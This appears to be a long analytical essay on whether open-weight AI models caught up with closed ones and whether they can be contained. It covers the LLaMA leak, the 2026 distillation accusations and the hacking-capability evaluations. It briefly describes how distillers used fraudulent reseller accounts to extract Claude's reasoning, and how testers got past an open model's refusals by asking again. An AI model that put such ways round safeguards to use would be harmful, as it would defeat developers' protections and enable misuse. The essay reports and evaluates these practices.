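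This can be consistent with Epoch's slightly growing lag because the two measure different things. SemiAnalysis timed how long it took to catch the first model of each era, and by then the closed companies had usually released better ones. For example, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in April 2026, but three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored almost 7 points higher on Epoch's index. Three cycles are also few to base a trend on, especially since SemiAnalysis chose the models and benchmarks for each one in hindsight.

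### A lead that has to be renewed

Sernau's claim that departing staff take secrets with them has held up well. By August 2026 several of Google's top researchers, including a co-leader of its Gemini models, had joined competing laboratories, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with several colleagues to found a company, although Google planned to invest in it.

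But people who leave do not necessarily work on open models. In June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's co-founder to run its AI work, and offered other recruits pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*. In April 2026 its new team released Muse Spark, a closed model developed in nine months that came within 3 points of the frontier on Epoch's index. Meta could evidently buy the knowledge needed to build such a model, but few organisations could afford to do the same.

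Size did not guarantee a lead either. Computing power may be necessary to stay at the frontier, but it was not enough to keep Google there. Google's Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in late 2025, and OpenAI declared an internal emergency in response. By August 2026, Google's models trailed those of the American leaders and even some open Chinese ones (Fortune, 2026). Google was then planning to spend $205 billion that year, according to The Week's *Google*.

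So no company had a moat in Buffett's sense, an advantage that lasts without constant new work, but the leaders were able to get ahead again. Cloutier and colleagues calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 213 days on average in the era of early scaling and every 51 days in the era of AI agents. At the faster rate, an open developer four months behind would see two more releases before it caught up with the first. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average.

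Prices are falling so quickly that a company that stopped improving its models would soon have little to charge for. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost more than halves in the four months an open model needs to catch up. List prices have fallen more slowly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold a year.

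### Whether people would pay

People paid for restricted models. Anthropic, which sells access to its closed Claude models, went public in November 2026 and raised about $81 billion, in what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever. Revenue is better evidence of this demand than the IPO, because a share price reflects expected profits. Cloutier and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown by more than $65 billion since it made its programming tool Claude Code generally available in May 2025.

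This does not quite refute Sernau, who said only that people would not pay when a free alternative was of comparable quality. Many of Anthropic's customers may have paid because the alternatives were worse. In Mozilla's comparison, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 rating points on professional knowledge work, which by the usual formula corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. When models had to find several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

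People's choices between models with similar scores are a closer test. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own selection of benchmarks, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable for their daily work. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products, such as Claude Code, but largely to benchmarks being an imperfect guide to real work. That is one firm's experience, but a Mozilla survey of developers also found an advantage for closed models. Open models reached production, meaning actual use in a product or service, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla blamed poor tooling rather than weak models. Closed services also tend to come with security and privacy certifications that businesses need.

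Open-weight models were still widely used. In the same survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights. OpenRouter's figures leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they are a poor measure of the whole market.

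Most of these users also paid for their models, because companies such as Fireworks charge to run models with trillions of weights. Mozilla put the price of the best open model at 60% of the leading closed model's. Sernau imagined people choosing between a paid model and a free one they could run themselves, but for the most capable models, the choice was between two paid services, with the open one cheaper and a few months behind.

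### What became of the advice

Sernau wanted Google to work with the open community and become a leader in it, which he thought would probably mean publishing the weights of its smaller models. Google did publish some, including Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion weights in June 2024 and a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion in April 2026. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, in versions with about 20 and 120 billion weights. Two days later it released GPT-5, a closed model that scored 9 points higher than the larger gpt-oss on Epoch AI's index. Both companies gave away small models while selling access to better ones, a more cautious strategy than Sernau had in mind.

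He named Meta as the one clear winner, because outsiders were improving its model for free and it could use their work in its own products. This looked right for a while, and Llama 3.1 405B was the strongest open-weight model of its time. Then Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, and critics alleged that its training data had included benchmark answers. Owning the model that everyone else built on had not kept Meta in the lead. When Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it did not release the weights, a departure from its Llama releases (Quartz, 2026). It hoped to open later versions.

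Meta changed direction again in August, when it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model based on Muse Spark, under a permissive licence, according to Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version*. It also promised to open the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, Ars Technica reported in *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and Fortune (2026) described his commitment to open models as a challenge to Chinese developers. By then, those developers had taken much of the role Sernau had expected Meta to play. Seven of the eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's top ten in August were Chinese, and in December Raschka ranked Amazon's Ergo, not a Meta model, as the best from the United States.

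## Whether open models could be contained

Sernau thought it pointless for Google and OpenAI to restrict how people used their models, since anyone who wanted an unrestricted model could download one. "This control is a fiction", he wrote in the memo that Patel and Ahmad published. Containment means keeping a capability under the control of its developer or a government. A developer can keep the weights private and try to stop competitors from training on the model's outputs. A government can regulate the few organisations that can afford pretraining. All three have had some effect, mostly by slowing the spread of a capability.

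### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It published the code, but researchers had to apply for the weights, and the licence allowed only non-commercial research. By 3 March someone had posted the weights as a torrent, which users download in pieces from one another, so there was no central copy to delete.

Meta told The Verge that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but that it still considered its release strategy a good balance between responsibility and openness. It also sent takedown requests to the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. Both complied, but the torrent kept circulating.

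In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Mark Zuckerberg in a letter that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely. They also complained that it lacked safeguards. LLaMA would write a note in which someone's son asks for money to get out of trouble, a common kind of fraud, whereas ChatGPT refused. The senators asked how Meta had assessed the risks before releasing the model. Their letter had no legal force, and six weeks later Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

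Meanwhile, the university groups had found a way to share their chatbots without sharing LLaMA. The Vicuna and Koala teams published only the difference between their weights and Meta's. If a weight was 0.0120 in LLaMA and 0.0123 in Vicuna, the file contained 0.0003. Anyone who had LLaMA could add the file to it and get Vicuna. The file was useless without LLaMA, but LLaMA was easy to find after the leak. LoRA add-ons also let people share their changes without sharing LLaMA, and the files were much smaller. Sernau, an engineer, considered these add-ons independent of Meta's licence, but his opinion had no legal authority.

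Companies had to take LLaMA's licence more seriously than individuals did, because prosecuting individuals was impractical. Nomic found "massive demand" for a version of GPT4All that businesses could use, according to Anand and colleagues, so it repeated the training on GPT-J, an older open model whose licence allowed commercial use. The result, GPT4All-J, was slightly worse, averaging 58.2 on Nomic's seven reasoning tests compared with 60.3 for the LLaMA version. Switching to GPT-J also did not resolve the issue of OpenAI's terms, because the training data still came largely from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Nomic went back to LLaMA for its next model because LLaMA was the better base.

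### OpenAI's terms and ShareGPT

OpenAI's terms of use prohibited customers from using its models to develop competing ones. Taori and colleagues gave this as one of three reasons for banning commercial use of Alpaca. The others were LLaMA's licence and the lack of adequate safety measures.

The day after Alpaca's release, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning about the dangers of AI, argued that such terms would not protect anyone. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*, he wrote that a company offering access to its model, even for a fee, was "giving away your business crown jewels", because competitors could nearly clone the model without doing the work of building a fine-tuning dataset. No court had yet tested a ban on selling imitations, and he thought people would share them as torrents even if a company enforced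 one. He expected only three kinds of AI company to make money: those with some other advantage, those that hid their models' inputs and outputs, and those that could successfully sue imitators.

Alpaca picked up much more of OpenAI's style than of its knowledge, so "nearly clone" was too strong. But Yudkowsky was right that the terms were easy to avoid. They applied to people who used OpenAI's service, and the Vicuna team didn't have to request answers from OpenAI because it collected its training data from ShareGPT, where other people had posted their conversations. The team still restricted its online demo to non-commercial use, citing OpenAI's terms as well as LLaMA's licence, so the terms had some influence even on a university group that had found a way around them.

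### The distillation accusations of 2026

Three years later, the alleged imitators were large companies seeking worked reasoning and programming skills, which transfer better than facts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. DeepSeek's total was only about three times the size of Alpaca's dataset, but its prompts were well chosen. In some, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces the kind of data used to train reasoning models. In others, it had Claude grade answers so that it could use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. MiniMax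 redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the developers went through resellers, who spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic attributed the campaigns through IP addresses, payment patterns and request details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic described it without publishing the records. The company also had an interest in the outcome and used the episode to argue for chip export restrictions it already supported.

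None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Other people accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion the year before to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The settlement is relevant to whether Anthropic deserves sympathy, but not to whether its accusations were true.

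Another accusation followed in June, when Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). American officials then suggested that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distillation. Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) replied that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. In September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

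The same month, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on large-scale distillation. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies listed GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. They also listed gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot had used, although OpenAI gives away that model's weights.

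Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. It was right that the technique is common, and Anthropic itself calls it legitimate in general, but the dispute is about fake accounts and broken terms of service.

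The best evidence from outside the two governments and the companies is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. It found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). The practice was evidently widespread, but how much it contributed to any one model is much less clear. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* made the same point in the spring, although its author favoured sanctions.

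### What governments and companies did about it

The American government was slow to act. In April 2026 the White House promised to share information with AI companies and to "explore" ways of holding foreign distillers accountable. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously backed a bill to identify and punish them. The bill would create a public list of offenders and allow, but not require, the president to freeze their assets. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported that by mid-October the government had not put any company on its trade blacklist over distillation.

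Uren doubted that such measures could work, because distillation was a by-product of a much larger grey market. Students, programmers and hobbyists in China also wanted access to American models, and resellers sold it for 70% to 90% less than the official price. The resellers could afford this partly because they also sold records of their customers' conversations to model developers. These records resemble the ShareGPT data, except that the users had not chosen to publish them. Closing the accounts of a few AI companies would not cut off that supply.

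Technical defences may have done more. In October, Anthropic stopped users from altering the history of a conversation, which Zhou describes as a way to limit the extraction of Claude's reasoning. The three security agencies advised companies to go further and subtly change their answers to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. They would have to tell distillers apart from customers, which Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told O'Brien was like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

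Still, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that the Chinese company Z.AI had missed the planned release date of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved. The claim comes from a single anonymous source. If it is right, companies can protect their outputs well enough to delay a competitor.

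### Regulating the few who can pretrain

Anyone with a few hundred dollars could fine-tune LLaMA, but only a few organisations can afford to pretrain a leading model. Pretraining requires large numbers of advanced chips, which are hard to hide and come from very few suppliers. A government might therefore ignore the thousands of people who fine-tune models and regulate only the developers of base models.

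The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it imposes extra duties on the developer even if the weights are open. LLaMA, the base model behind all five chatbots of 2023, would have been exempt from these duties. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per training token, which gives about 5.5 × 10²³ operations for the largest LLaMA, or one-eighteenth of the threshold.

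A more serious difficulty is that several of the few developers who can pretrain leading models publish their weights. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI all do, and one release is enough to make a capability available everywhere. The American government cannot order a Chinese company to keep its weights private, and it has made little effort to stop American companies from publishing theirs. Its voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking capabilities of leading models reportedly did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

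The US government does have some control over chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent time on advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for such access on a large scale. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) covered its announcement. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost this access entirely, and GLM-5.5 could slip into 2027.

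Better engineering might offset part of the effect of chip controls. Z.AI says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, perform as well as models with two to three trillion. Chip controls limit how capable the next open-weight model will be, but they do not affect whether a company releases the weights of a model it has trained.

Even effective regulation would have a drawback, because licensing the few companies that can pretrain models would give official approval to their control of the technology. Anand and colleagues admitted that unfiltered models such as GPT4All could help malicious users, for example by providing instructions for building bioweapons. But they were more worried about a few "increasingly secretive research groups" controlling the technology, and preferred to make it as widely available as possible.

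### The marginal-risk debate

Whether containment is justified depends on how much danger an open model adds to what already exists. Taori and colleagues at Stanford considered Alpaca's release in these terms in March 2023. They recognised that publishing the recipe would show that models could be imitated cheaply, which might help people with bad intentions but might also prompt others to prepare defences. Once the recipe was public, they argued, releasing the data and training code added little risk because others could easily follow such a simple recipe.

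Alpaca's developers were more careful with the online demo. They ran its output through OpenAI's content filter and added a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words that makes machine-written text easier to detect. They knew that anyone who trained a similar model could avoid both. They later closed the demo because it was expensive to host and the filters were inadequate, but they could no longer withdraw the 52,000 training examples.

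The debate soon moved on to more capable models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) accepted that openness had been good for most software, but argued that some models of the near future might be too dangerous to release, at least at first. It recommended other ways of getting the benefits of openness, such as releasing a model in stages or giving researchers supervised access.

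Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that much of the research on misuse had not measured marginal risk, the additional risk compared with closed models and existing technology, after taking defences into account. For example, a model's ability to describe how to make a dangerous pathogen matters little if a web search gives the same information. They found too little evidence to estimate marginal risk for most kinds of misuse, but did not claim that it was zero. They also acknowledged that developers cannot monitor open models or take them back.

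The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, took a similar view in a July 2024 report on models with widely available weights. It found too little evidence either to restrict such models or to rule out future restrictions, and advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

This was reasonable for the models of 2024, but marginal risk has to be measured again as models improve. The choice of baseline also matters, because each open release may add little to the one before it even if the total increase over several years is large. Sernau's remark about control has a similar weakness. People can choose a free model for unsanctioned purposes only if one is good enough, and free models usually take some months to match the newest capabilities.

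### What a delay is worth

Researchers have measured the lag between closed and open models better for hacking than for any other dangerous capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

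The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. The main one has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusted this result less because it had fewer tests of this kind. The simulated networks also had no one defending them, so the tests measure what a model can do against a weak target.

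Open models had not yet matched the large advances that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open model when it came out. Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model, does not mean the gap had grown since July, because Epoch used different tests.

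Defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally capable models without safeguards. Developers of closed models can watch for misuse and ban accounts, but open models have weak safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Attackers also save money by waiting for open models. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

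A few months are enough only if fixes reach users in that time. Open-source developers often publish the code for a fix before they send users the update, and attackers can see from the code where the weakness is. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes to Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

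Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, a critic of open release whom The Next Web also quoted, thought this was overstated because hospitals can't change their methods in a week, as a criminal group can.

If a release turns out to be a mistake, only a closed model can be withdrawn. In 2026 American export controls cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it after the government lifted the controls at the end of June. Z.AI could remove GLM-5.2 from its website, but every copy people had already downloaded would still work.
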